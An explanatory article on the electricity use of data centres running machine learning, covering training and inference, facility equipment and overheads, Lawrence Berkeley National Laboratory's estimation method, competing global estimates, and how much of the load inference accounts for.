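# The environmental impact of data centres running machine learning, and how much of their load is inference

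## What are training and inference, and what in a data centre uses electricity?

A data centre is a building that houses computers and the equipment that powers, connects and cools them. Some of those computers do machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The result is a model, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is the computing that sets those parameters from data. Inference is running a trained model to produce an output, such as a translation, a forecast or a reply to a question. Serving is inference that companies do for users or customers.

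Most accounts of data centres' environmental impact start with electricity. Power stations emit carbon dioxide and consume water, and nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat, which the operator has to remove.

Chatbots are the best-known use of machine learning, and *What you need to know about AI energy use*, an overview for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes the language models behind them as the fastest-growing driver of AI's energy demand (Ostrovsky, 2026). But data centres ran machine learning long before chatbots. Search engines use it to rank results, video sites to recommend the next video, and advertising systems to pick which advert a visitor sees. Other models subtitle videos, sort photographs, recognise speech or forecast the weather. *Energy and AI*, a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2025), covers many of these uses and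 notes that some models run entirely outside data centres. The models in a self-driving car, for example, typically run on hardware in the car because waiting for a distant server would take too long. A figure for the electricity use of "AI" can therefore include much more than chatbots and still omit some machine learning.

### One model, from experiments to public use

Companies rarely publish how they build their models, so the best-documented example is an open model. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released the Olmo 3 family of language models, the larger of which has 32 billion parameters. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) worked out how much electricity each stage of its development used.

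The Olmo 3 team began with experiments, trying different mixtures of training data and different settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Some runs failed, and others only ruled something out. These experiments count as research computing, which is all the computing a developer uses to make models, and they took more chip time than the final training runs did.

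The next stage was pretraining, the longest part of a final training run. The model gets a stretch of text and predicts the next token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. The computer compares the prediction with the actual next token. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, and adjusts them all slightly. This repeats over an enormous quantity of text. For Olmo 3, two shorter stages followed, one on more carefully chosen data and one on long documents.

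Post-training then trained the resulting model to answer questions. The model first imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally went through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the team's technical report, it took about 56 days to get from the start of training to the evaluation of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, using a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips. Post-training took about nine of those days. During post-training, the team was still searching for good settings, and for the imitation stage it tried four learning rates side by side for 36 hours, each on 256 chips.

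After training, the parameters stay fixed and an operator copies them onto servers. When a user sends a request, the model processes the whole prompt and then writes its reply one token at a time, with another pass through the model for each token. There is no backward step, because nothing needs adjusting. Ostrovsky puts a typical reply at roughly 100 trillion calculations and the training of a recent leading model at around 10<sup>26</sup>. On those figures, about a trillion replies require as many calculations as one final training run. ChatGPT alone was receiving 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, according to the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), and at that rate it would produce a trillion replies in 400 days. However, counts of calculations are only a rough guide to electricity use, and this comparison leaves out all the experiments.

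### Inference inside training

Training and inference overlap more than their definitions suggest, mostly because of reinforcement learning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the process as a loop. The model generates answers to a batch of tasks, a program or another model scores them, and the training software updates the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The loop then repeats with new answers, because the model has changed. The generating step, called rollout, is inference, and it uses the same software engines that companies use to serve models.

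*RollPacker* (2025), a paper on speeding up this loop, gives a sense of the quantities. Its tests used batches of 128 tasks with eight attempts at each, so one turn of the loop produces 1,024 answers, each up to about 16,000 tokens long. The training method in those tests grades each answer against the other attempts at the same task:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The right answers therefore score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that task, although the chips have used electricity to generate all eight answers.

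Inference takes up more of the loop when answers are longer. In the *RollPacker* tests, which ran a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 chips, generating answers (the inference step) took about 70% of the time and updating the model took 21% to 23%. In their own runs, Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% for generation with fairly short answers and 58% with longer chains of reasoning, and they cite other work that found over 90% with very long outputs.

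These are proportions of time, and generation's share of the electricity may be even larger. In the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, one set of chips generated answers and another updated the model. Morrison and colleagues estimate that the generating chips drew about 600 watts each. The updating chips drew only 130 to 220 watts, because they spent about three-quarters of their time waiting for answers. Morrison and colleagues call the generating side "functionally identical" to running a model at large scale for users.

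Besides the inference in reinforcement learning, the Olmo team ran inference on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to generate artificial training examples and to remove problems that were already too easy for the model. This inference happened before some of the training that used its results.

Unlike a slow reply to a customer, which delays only that customer, a slow rollout can hold up the whole batch, so the longest answers determine how long the batch takes. Gholipour and colleagues add that, in training, the probabilities the model assigned to each token have to agree with those the training software computes, or the update goes wrong.

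Estimates of electricity use that sort computing by type of operation count rollouts as inference, while those that sort by purpose count them as training. Two estimates could disagree about the balance between training and inference for this reason alone. "Serving" is a safer term than "inference" for the electricity used when the public uses a model, because it excludes rollouts, which are not run for customers.

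### The parts of a data centre

Electricity usually arrives from the grid as high-voltage alternating current. Transformers lower the voltage, and other equipment converts it to the low-voltage direct current that chips run on. Each conversion loses a little energy as heat. As racks of servers grow more powerful, designers want to distribute direct current at 800 volts instead of the usual alternating current at 400 volts. According to the IEA, doubling the voltage allows copper cables a quarter of the size to carry the same power, and using direct current removes some of the conversions.

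Servers use most of the electricity, around 60% on average in modern data centres according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, though the share varies widely between sites. An ordinary server runs on central processing units (CPUs), which are general-purpose chips. An AI server usually adds accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A single top-end GPU can draw about 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a toaster. The server's CPUs, memory, network cards and, usually, fans also draw power.

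Servers are mounted in racks, and the power each rack draws has risen quickly. According to the IEA, a rack of Nvidia's AI hardware held 32 GPUs and drew about 13 kilowatts in 2020. A rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation holds 72 GPUs and draws 130 kilowatts. Nvidia has announced 600-kilowatt racks, each of which would be the size of a household fridge and have the same peak demand as about 65 homes.

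Storage systems, which hold data and backups, use around 5% of a typical site's electricity, and networking equipment uses up to 5%. Chips that train one model together have to keep exchanging results, so a large training cluster needs a very fast network.

Cooling's share of electricity use varies more than that of anything else on the list. The IEA puts it at about 7% at an efficient hyperscale site, the kind Google or Amazon runs, and over 30% at a less efficient site that a company keeps for its own use. Air alone cannot easily carry enough heat away from the densest racks, so newer sites pump liquid through metal plates that absorb heat from the servers. The liquid passes the heat to a separate stream of water, which releases it outdoors.

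Finally, data centres have backup batteries, which take over at once if the supply fails, and generators, often diesel, which cover longer outages. Both sit unused most of the time. At AI sites, batteries also help smooth the swings in power demand that occur when thousands of chips working in step pause together. The IEA cites swings of tens of megawatts in under a second, which can damage equipment and disturb the local grid. Capacitors can absorb the fastest swings and batteries the slower ones.

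A chip's own consumption is therefore a poor guide to how much electricity its data centre uses. Morrison and colleagues multiply the power of their GPUs by 1.74 to include the rest of the computing equipment, and then by 1.2 for cooling and other overheads. Together these multiply GPU power by about 2.1, so slightly less than half of the electricity reaches the GPUs. The IEA gets a similar result for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, whose GPUs had a combined maximum power of around 10 megawatts, compared with about 22 for the full set of equipment. Ostrovsky also puts the share at less than half. All three rely on Epoch AI's work for the equipment around the chips, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Ostrovsky stresses cooling, but Morrison and colleagues' multipliers imply that the other computing equipment uses about twice as much electricity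 as cooling and all other overheads combined.

### Power, energy and how hard the machines work

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which something uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over time. A machine that draws 1,000 watts for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour of energy. News reports about data centres tend to give power, in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (billions), while national statistics give energy, in terawatt-hours (TWh). A year has 8,760 hours, so a data centre drawing one gigawatt all year uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh.

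Operators build in spare capacity for maintenance and failures, and few sites draw their maximum power around the clock. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) assume that data centres use about half of the grid capacity they request. On that assumption, a site with a one-gigawatt connection uses about 4.4 TWh a year. Multiplying announced gigawatts by 8.76 to get terawatt-hours a year assumes full power all year, so it will probably overestimate electricity use.

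Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures a building's overhead by dividing the total electricity a facility uses by the electricity its computing equipment uses. If the equipment uses 10 megawatt-hours and the whole site uses 12, the PUE is 1.2. The best hyperscale sites reach 1.1 to 1.2, according to the IEA, compared with 1.5 to 1.7 for older ones. Going from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts the overhead by two-thirds, from 0.6 to 0.2 units of electricity for each unit the computing equipment uses, but cuts the total by only a quarter. PUE doesn't measure whether the equipment is doing any work. Idle servers still count as computing equipment, so a site full of them can have an excellent PUE.

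Estimating what a server uses takes three more terms. Rated power is the most it can draw according to its maker. Idle power is what it draws when it is on but has no work. Utilisation is its average computing intensity over a year, as a share of its maximum. Smith and colleagues combine them like this:

average power = (working power × utilisation) + (idle power × (1 − utilisation))

Working power is somewhat below rated power, since servers rarely reach the maker's limit. For example, a hypothetical server rated at 10 kilowatts might draw 8 when working and 2 when idle. It would average 6.8 kilowatts at 80% utilisation and 3.2 at 20%, so at the lower utilisation it would do a quarter of the work using almost half the electricity.

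Both utilisation levels are assumptions in the study, which uses 80% for training servers and a level for inference servers that rises to 20% by 2030. The laboratory's previous edition, from 2024, assumed 40% for inference, but the laboratory lowered the figure after several industry experts said it was too high. Idle power is also disputed. The study puts it at 20% of rated power, based on laboratory measurements, but some experts suggested that it could reach 50% in commercial data centres, where operators may keep servers in a more active state so that they respond faster. If the hypothetical server idled at 5 kilowatts instead of 2, its average power at 20% utilisation would rise from 3.2 to 5.6 kilowatts.

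The gap in utilisation arises because a training run is one long job that does not depend on the time of day or on when users send requests. The developer has the data ready, starts the run on as many chips as it can get, and keeps them going day and night for weeks, because idle chips cost money. The chips do pause for faults and to exchange data, and parts of training can leave them far from busy, as the waiting chips in the Olmo 3 reinforcement learning show.

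Inference requests rise when users are awake and at work and fall when they sleep. Users expect answers within seconds, so the operator can't hold afternoon requests until night. It has to install enough servers for the busiest moments, and many of them are lightly used for the rest of the day unless the operator finds other work for them. Agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, may weaken this pattern because, as the IEA points out, they can keep running when nobody is waiting for a reply.

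## How much electricity do data centres use, and how much of it is due to machine learning?

Data centres worldwide used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, around 1.5% of the world's total and 17% more than in 2024, according to the IEA. World electricity demand grew by 3% in the same year, according to the IEA press release *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

Most of the growth came from machine learning. The IEA estimates that consumption at AI-focused data centres, meaning sites with large numbers of servers that contain accelerators, rose by 50% in 2025. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives the agency's figures for the year as 155 TWh at AI-focused sites and 330 TWh at other data centres. A 50% rise to 155 TWh means that AI-focused sites used about 103 TWh in 2024, so they added roughly 52 of the extra 69 TWh.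 Consumption at the other sites grew by only about 5%.

The IEA attributes 85% of this consumption to the United States (224 TWh), China (117 TWh) and Europe (72 TWh). Data centres use more than a fifth of all electricity in Ireland and more than a quarter in the US state of Virginia, according to Our World in Data.

The IEA also divides the total by type of site. In 2025, hyperscale sites used 200 TWh, colocation and service-provider sites (which mostly house other companies' computing) used 170 TWh, and sites that companies keep for themselves used 115 TWh. Cooling and other overheads accounted for about 54 TWh of that 115 TWh, but only 23 TWh of the 200 TWh used by hyperscale sites.

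### How the Berkeley model works

All these figures come from a model, because data on the sector are patchy. The IEA took its method from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), which has developed it over two decades. The laboratory counts the machines, estimates how much power each one draws, and adds the building's overheads.

Other researchers have started from demand, for example by multiplying the electricity used by one request by the number of users. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, calls this approach a weak extrapolation. In an earlier review of 258 estimates of data-centre energy from 46 publications, he found only two reliable sources, one of which was LBNL.

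LBNL's count starts with estimates of how many servers and accelerators are shipped to the United States each year, which it buys from IDC, a market research firm. In the latest edition of the laboratory's report, Smith and colleagues put accelerator shipments at just over seven million in 2024. GPUs made up 73% of these, and the rest were application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips such as Google's TPU that companies design for their own machine learning.

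The model then sorts the chips into servers, with two, four or eight GPUs in each GPU server and an average of six chips in each ASIC server, or five from 2026. One of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks counts as 18 servers with four GPUs each. On this basis, the chips shipped in 2024 filled more than 1.5 million servers. The laboratory also counts some servers without accelerators as AI servers. These have two CPUs, like many ordinary servers, but more memory and better networking, and their owners bought them for AI work.

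Shipments then have to become a stock of working machines, which LBNL calls the installed base:

installed base = last year's installed base + this year's shipments − this year's retirements

Smith and colleagues assume that servers with accelerators last five years, so those shipped in 2019 are no longer counted in 2024. They assume that recent servers without accelerators last 5.7 years. They estimate that the United States had 30.9 million servers in 2024, 4.2 million of which had accelerators.

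LBNL then estimates the average power of each type of server from its rated power. LBNL's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025), the previous edition, drew on measurements of servers with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts. Average power ranged from 4.6 kilowatts in one run that trained an image-recognition model to 7.8 kilowatts in a run that trained a language model with 13 billion parameters. Across the training runs, the servers averaged 74% of rated power. LBNL used 70% in its model, reasoning that some commercial work will not push the hardware as hard. Measured idle power was about 18% of rated power, slightly below the 20% used in the model.

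With working power at 70% of rated power and idle power at 20%, the laboratory's formula for average power reduces to:

average power = rated power × (0.2 + 0.5 × utilisation)

So an H100 server averages about 6.1 kilowatts at 80% utilisation and 3.1 at 20%.

The last step adds everything up and includes the building:

annual electricity = installed base × average power × 8,760 hours × PUE

LBNL estimates electricity use separately for each category of equipment, including storage and networking. For buildings that house AI equipment, Smith and colleagues use a PUE of 1.145 in 2024, compared with an average of 1.45 for all US data centres. A million H100 servers in such buildings would use about 61 TWh a year at 80% utilisation but only 31 TWh at 20%, so the assumed utilisation can change the estimate by a factor of about two.

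The PUE values are simulated too. LBNL models cooling systems in the local climate and assumes that they run as designed, though it admits they rarely do. It gives the example of a room where some air-conditioning units add moisture to the air while others remove it.

### The result for the United States

Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, which was 4.7% of the country's electricity and 14% more than in 2023. Cooling, power conversion and other building overheads used 31% of the total, and networking equipment used 4.5%.

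According to LBNL, US data centres' electricity use stayed at about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016. It began to climb in 2017, when servers with accelerators first became numerous enough to affect the total. Those servers used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023. Conventional servers also roughly doubled their consumption between 2014 and 2023, from about 30 TWh to nearly 60 TWh, so machine learning accounts for much of the rise but not all of it.

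Estimates of past electricity use also change between editions. The previous edition gave 176 TWh for 2023, whereas the new growth rate implies about 168 TWh. Smith and colleagues attribute the change mainly to lower reported GPU shipments in 2023 and 2024 and to new assumptions about servers that run inference.

Two other estimates for 2024 are close to the laboratory's. The IEA puts US consumption at 183 TWh, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US research body for the power industry, gives a range of 177 to 192 TWh, according to Mytton. The IEA's figure is weak confirmation because the agency uses the same method and many of the same inputs. EPRI's range is more useful because its method has different problems. EPRI starts from existing and announced construction projects, then assumes how many will be finished and how heavily they will run.

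Because the IEA relies on LBNL, its figures for the rest of the world also use US estimates of server lifetimes, power and utilisation. For utilisation, it cites LBNL's 2024 edition, which was published before the laboratory cut its assumption for inference servers from 40% to 20% or less. In the formula above, that cut lowers a server's average power by at least a quarter, so the IEA's estimate for machine learning may be too high if the newer assumption is right.

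### Three meanings of "AI electricity"

Estimates of AI's electricity use differ partly because they cover different things. The IEA's estimate of 155 TWh is for AI-focused sites and includes electricity for cooling and the rest of the building. This was 32% of all data-centre electricity in 2025 and, by Our World in Data's calculation, about 0.5% of the world's electricity.

Gartner (2026), a market research firm, counts what it calls AI-optimised servers and puts cooling in a separate category. It puts these servers' electricity use at 95 TWh out of a total of 447 TWh (21%) in 2025, and expects it to reach 175 TWh out of 565 TWh (31%) in 2026. The 31% is not directly comparable with the IEA's 32%, because the two percentages are for different years and measure different things.

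Some of the 159 TWh that Gartner lists under "cooling and other infrastructure" in 2025 supports AI servers and should be included in any estimate of machine learning's full demand, but Gartner does not say how much. If AI servers take a share in proportion to their electricity use, their total rises from 95 to about 147 TWh, close to the IEA's 155. That is probably an overestimate, because AI servers tend to be in newer and more efficient buildings. With LBNL's PUE of 1.145 for AI facilities, the total would be only 109 TWh. Counting this infrastructure can therefore raise the estimate by about half without any change in the number of servers.

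LBNL's figures for 2030 show the same distinction within a single model. In the laboratory's central projection, which has US data centres using 649 TWh, Smith and colleagues attribute 55% of the total to AI servers. They expect a PUE of 1.136 at AI facilities by then, so with the building's overheads the share becomes:

55% × 1.136 ≈ 62%

Using that year's average PUE for all US data centres, 1.36, would give 75%, but this would attribute the inefficiency of older buildings to AI servers. The 62% figure excludes the storage and network switches that AI servers use, because LBNL counts those separately.

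| What the estimate counts | Source and area | Year | Electricity | Share of all data-centre electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused sites, with cooling | IEA, world | 2025 | 155 TWh | 32% |
| AI servers only | Gartner, world | 2025 | 95 TWh | 21% |
| AI servers only | Gartner, world | 2026 (forecast) | 175 TWh | 31% |
| AI servers only | Smith and colleagues, US | 2030 (projection) | about 357 TWh | 55% |
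| AI servers with cooling | Calculated from Smith and colleagues, US | 2030 (projection) | about 405 TWh | 62% |

None of these categories matches machine learning exactly. A small model that ranks search results on an ordinary server counts as conventional computing, while an accelerator that runs a physics simulation may count as AI. Agents make AI and conventional computing harder to separate, because between calls to the model they search databases, run code and fetch files, much of it on CPUs. Mytton quotes Amazon telling investors that such work is "driving massive CPU demand". Estimates that count only AI servers will miss part of this work.

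### Why some totals are much higher or lower

The Energy Institute, a professional body that publishes a widely used annual review of energy statistics, estimates that data centres used 788 TWh of electricity in 2025, over 60% more than the IEA's total for that year. The institute's figures come from S&P Global, a financial data company. Our World in Data compared them with the IEA's and identified cryptocurrency mining, which S&P includes and the IEA does not, as the main difference. Mining probably uses 150 to 200 TWh a year, so it accounts for between half and two-thirds of the gap.

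The remaining 100 to 150 TWh probably comes from a difference in method. S&P starts with the capacity of data centres and assumes how heavily they use it, and small changes in that assumption change the estimate a great deal. The IEA, for example, estimates that the world's data centres had 114 gigawatts of installed capacity in 2025 and used 48% of it on average. At 60%, the same capacity would use about 600 TWh, which is roughly the Energy Institute's figure without the mining. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because neither organisation publishes a detailed breakdown of its method, as Our World in Data notes.

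Gartner's world total for 2025 is only 8% below the IEA's, but their US figures differ much more. Gartner expects US data centres to use about 204 TWh in 2026, including about 68 TWh at dedicated AI data centres, according to the Tom's Hardware news article *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*. The IEA's US figure is already 224 TWh for 2025, and LBNL's growth rates imply about 300 TWh in 2026. Gartner's forecast would require US consumption to have barely grown since 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the amount of AI hardware that companies have installed there.

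### What the companies publish

Some companies that own data centres publish how much electricity they buy. The IEA added up the figures for Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta. The four used 110 TWh in 2024, 20% more than the year before. Their 2024 use was about a quarter of the IEA's total for all data centres.

The IEA derived one of the four figures, Amazon's, from the company's reporting on water, presumably by dividing the water its data centres use by the litres they need per kilowatt-hour. Company reports also arrive late. When the IEA published its analysis in April 2026, none of the four companies had reported for 2025, when electricity consumption at AI-focused sites grew by half.

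The bigger limitation is that these are totals for whole companies. An annual figure for Google covers Search, YouTube, email and cloud customers along with its Gemini models, and nothing in it shows how much went to machine learning. Google and OpenAI have separately published figures for the electricity behind a typical text request, but these do not fill the gap. The IEA worked out what would happen if people sent 10 billion requests a day, four times ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, and each used a generous 1 watt-hour:

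10 billion × 1 watt-hour × 365 days ≈ 3.6 TWh a year

That is about 2% of the electricity used at AI-focused sites. The rest must go to other work, such as training, video generation, running agents and serving business customers, or to idle machines that are switched on. The IEA notes that no company that publishes per-request figures has said how it will divide its planned capacity among these uses. The IEA has called for more systematic disclosure.

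### Problems with the shipment data

Without better company data, the estimates depend on chip counts, which are uncertain because analysts can rarely count the chips directly. Smith and colleagues explain that analysts instead gather reports from server makers and data on chip factories' spending and the output of the special memory that accelerators need. Analysts also estimate vendors' revenue from accelerators and divide it by an average price to get the number of units. For example, $30 billion in revenue implies a million chips at an average price of $30,000, but only 750,000 at $40,000.

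The average price is hard to estimate because the products keep changing. Between IDC's recent releases, the forecast number of chips fell sharply, by as much as half for 2030, while the forecast revenue rose. Smith and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards fewer, more expensive and more powerful chips. Electricity use therefore does not necessarily fall in proportion to the number of chips, and the laboratory also has to revise its estimate of power per chip.

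ASICs are even harder to count. The manufacturers that make them for Google, Amazon and Meta usually report their revenue from custom chips as a single sum, and the companies that use the chips rarely disclose how many they have. IDC has only a worldwide figure for ASICs and uses it as the US figure too. LBNL does the same because it has no better figure, although Google rents out TPUs in the Netherlands and Taiwan, among other places. Including chips abroad raises the US estimate. On the other hand, Omdia, another research firm, forecasts many more ASICs than IDC does, though its count may include chips unrelated to AI.

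Nobody outside the companies knows how long the machines last. Smith and colleagues cite reports that some accelerators fail or retire after one to three years, and evidence that others run for well over five. Google says it still has eight-year-old TPUs in full use. Assuming a shorter life lowers the estimated electricity use, because the model keeps purchases the same and removes old machines sooner.

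The method also treats a server as running once it has shipped. This was reasonable when buyers could plug servers in soon after delivery, but Gartner now describes AI capacity as "constrained by power availability". A server waiting for a building or a grid connection uses no electricity, so if many of the newest servers are waiting, estimates based on shipments will be too high for the most recent years.

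## What share of machine learning's electricity goes to inference?

Nobody has measured how the world's machine-learning electricity is split between training and inference. Google measured its own split in the years before ChatGPT came out. Most newer figures come from market models or the judgement of people in the industry, and they differ on whether training or inference uses more.

### What Google and Meta disclosed

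In 2019, Nvidia estimated that inference made up 80% to 90% of machine-learning work, and Amazon claimed that it made up 90% of machine-learning demand in the cloud. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), a technical report from a team led by David Patterson, cites both figures to support the view that most companies use more energy running models than training them. However, the figures describe work and demand, not energy. Both companies had also designed chips solely for inference, which gave them a reason to stress its importance.

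The same team used better evidence in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022). They calculated Google's split between training and inference from its own records for one week of April in 2019, 2020 and 2021. They added up the electricity used by every GPU and TPU in Google's data centres, the attached servers and network equipment, and the buildings' overheads. They could tell training jobs from inference jobs on those chips. Some inference also ran on ordinary CPUs, so they measured the processor time the inference software used and converted it into electricity with readings from power sensors.

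In all three years, inference used about three-fifths of Google's machine-learning energy and training used the rest. Machine learning accounted for 10% to 15% of the company's total electricity use, which was 15.4 TWh in 2020. Inference therefore used roughly 0.9 to 1.4 TWh that year, equivalent to less than 1% of the 155 TWh that the IEA estimates for AI-focused sites in 2025.

Google's figure of 60% for inference is probably a little too high. Patterson and colleagues note that some of the CPU software they counted also does other work, and that they may have counted some CPUs twice. They assigned all the CPU use to inference, so both errors would raise its share. The measurements also covered research and testing, so the 60% probably includes some inference that Google's researchers ran for themselves.

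Meta reported in 2022 that it divided the power capacity of its AI infrastructure 10:20:70 between experiments, training and inference. Capacity is the power a company sets aside for its machines, and machines that spend much of the day waiting for requests use much less than that. So Meta's 70% and Google's 60% don't necessarily conflict.

The split between training and inference affects which efficiency measures are worthwhile. Patterson's team gave the example of a model that uses 10% of its energy in training and 90% in serving. A new design that doubles the training energy but cuts the serving energy by a fifth would lower the total from 100 units to 92 (20 + 72). If training instead used 40% of the energy and serving 60%, as the team later found across Google, the same design would raise the total to 128 units (80 + 48).

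### Which is larger now?

In 2026, the IEA wrote that the balance of AI's energy use had "already shifted decisively from training to inference", but gave no figure or source. Chatbots answering simple questions could not have caused such a shift. Even if inference took only just over half of the electricity at AI-focused sites, the 3.6 TWh a year that the IEA attributes to text requests would be about 5% of the electricity used for inference.

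Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory assume that training took about 35% of the power that US AI servers drew in 2024 and will take roughly 20% in 2030, which leaves about 65% and 80% for inference. The shares come from Omdia's proprietary data on server workloads. They say industry experts also told them that inference was taking a growing share of activity and spending. They assign every AI server without an accelerator to inference, because such servers are unsuitable for most training. They use the split only as an input to their model, to estimate how busy the average AI server is.

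Other analysts think training was still ahead in 2025. Bizo (2025), in *Gen AI power consumption surges higher faster*, an analysis for the Uptime Institute, expected training to dominate for longer than previously thought, because companies were still investing mainly in training more and larger models. His estimate of about 38 TWh a year is a quarter of the IEA's figure for AI-focused sites and covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or video. Leaving out the older systems that rank search results and choose adverts probably lowers inference's share, since services with billions of users put inference ahead at Google. Bizo and the IEA could therefore both be right about different sets of machines. Bizo calls the split between training and inference "perhaps the single greatest source of uncertainty" in projecting generative AI's energy use.

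Training also uses more electricity than inference according to two papers on data centres and the power grid. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) attributes most of the power use at AI-centred sites to training and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes inference as a minority of AI's computing energy but gives no figure. Grid engineers have a particular reason to concentrate on training because power swings at large training sites can disturb the grid. According to *From Barrier to Bridge*, inference usually runs at smaller sites of 10 to 30 megawatts, which look more like ordinary commercial customers to a utility. Engineers who look mainly at the largest sites could therefore underestimate inference's share.

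Forecasts of when inference will overtake training vary. JLL's *2026 Global Data Centre Outlook* attributes most AI demand in 2025 to training and forecasts that inference could overtake it in 2027. JLL does not explain how it reached that date, and it says the growth of inference depends on applications that "don't yet exist at scale".

McKinsey's *The next big shifts in AI workloads and hyperscaler strategies* models worldwide data-centre demand as 20.9 gigawatts for inference and 23.1 for training in 2025, rising to 93.3 and 62.2 in 2030. McKinsey says inference will overtake training "by 2030", but at the growth rates it gives, 35% a year for inference and 22% for training, both would reach about 28.2 gigawatts in 2026. McKinsey also warns that better chips and software, along with delays in permits and grid connections, could slow growth to between 4% and 7% a year. If inference grew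 at 7% while training kept to its forecast, inference would reach only about 29 gigawatts in 2030, less than half of training's total.

ABI Research's *Cloud AI External Workload Capacity Consumption by Type* (2026) gives the latest date, forecasting that inference will pass training in 2033. As its title indicates, the forecast covers only external cloud workloads, so it may exclude much of the inference that companies such as Google and Meta run for their own products.

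Most of these forecasters sell something to the industry. Omdia and ABI Research sell market data, McKinsey sells consulting, JLL arranges property deals, and the Uptime Institute certifies data centres and advises their operators. They all gain when people expect growth, but it is less obvious that they gain from a particular split. JLL and McKinsey come closest to doing so, since both argue that inference will require more sites near users, and both advise on work such as choosing and financing sites. The IEA and the Berkeley laboratory are public bodies, but they are not fully independent of the market researchers, because the laboratory takes its split from Omdia and the IEA uses Omdia's data on chip shipments.

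### What the percentages divide

Inference's share of machine learning can be measured by the number of machines, their rated power, the electricity they use, the calculations they perform or the money companies spend on them. These measures can give very different percentages for the same equipment.

The number of calculations is a particularly poor proxy for electricity use. At Google, machine learning accounted for 70% to 80% of the calculations that Patterson and colleagues counted, but only 10% to 15% of the energy. Taking the middle of both ranges, a machine-learning calculation used about a twentieth as much energy as any other calculation. This is partly because accelerators are very efficient at arithmetic. Patterson and colleagues put the energy of reading from main memory at about 6,000 times that of a simple calculation. A language model has to read its parameters again for each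 new token, although one reading can serve several users' requests. Inference can therefore use more electricity per calculation than training, so dividing electricity between them according to their calculations may understate inference's share.

Spending on chips can misrepresent inference's share of electricity, because one year's spending mostly reflects new and expensive hardware, while all the hardware still running uses electricity. If a company buys the newest chips for training and moves its old ones to inference, inference's share of chip spending will be lower than its share of the machines.

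Inference's share also depends on whether an estimate covers one model or a whole fleet. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) cites a calculation by Chien and coauthors for a hypothetical language model that receives as many requests as a search engine. Inference would use 1,386 times as much energy as training GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, or 99.9% of the total. Patterson and colleagues put GPT-3's training at 1,287 megawatt-hours, so the inference would use only about 1.8 TWh. The calculation compares a search engine's entire traffic with a single training run, but real companies keep training new models and running experiments. The same study also cites older estimates for individual deployments, which put inference's share at 35% to 60%.

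One laboratory's figure is also a poor guide to machine learning as a whole, because a laboratory that develops new models uses a lot of electricity for research, while a bank that rents servers to run a finished model may do no training at all.

| Source | What it divides | Machines covered | Year | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterson and colleagues | Electricity, including overheads | Google | 2019–2021 | About 60%, measured |
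| Meta | Power capacity | Meta | Published 2022 | 70%, company figure |
| Smith and colleagues, from Omdia | Power draw of AI servers | United States | 2024 | About 65%, assumed |
| Smith and colleagues, from Omdia | Power draw of AI servers | United States | 2030 | About 80%, assumed |
| Bizo | Workloads | Generative AI, world | 2025 | Under half, judgement |
| JLL | Workloads | World | 2025 | Under half, method not given |
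| McKinsey | Demand in gigawatts | World | 2025 | 47.5%, modelled |
| McKinsey | Demand in gigawatts | World | 2030 | 60%, forecast |
| ABI Research | Capacity | External cloud workloads | 2033 | Passes half, forecast |

The highest recent projection is from Schneider Electric, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres. In its middle case, inference accounts for 85% of AI's computing load by 2028, according to the study of H100 servers.

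### From a share of machines to a share of electricity

Suppose a company has 100 identical servers, each with a rated power of 10 kilowatts. It uses 75 to serve users and 25 to train models. As in the earlier example of a 10-kilowatt server, each draws 8 kilowatts when working and 2 when idle. At the Berkeley laboratory's utilisation levels for 2030, which are 80% for training and 20% for inference, a training server averages 6.8 kilowatts and a serving one 3.2. The electricity then divides like this:

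serving: 75 × 3.2 = 240 kilowatts

training: 25 × 6.8 = 170 kilowatts

serving's share: 240 / (240 + 170) ≈ 59%

So serving runs on three-quarters of the company's machines and uses about 59% of the electricity. It would use 32% of the electricity if it had half the machines, 50% if it had 68% of them, and 81% if it had 90%.

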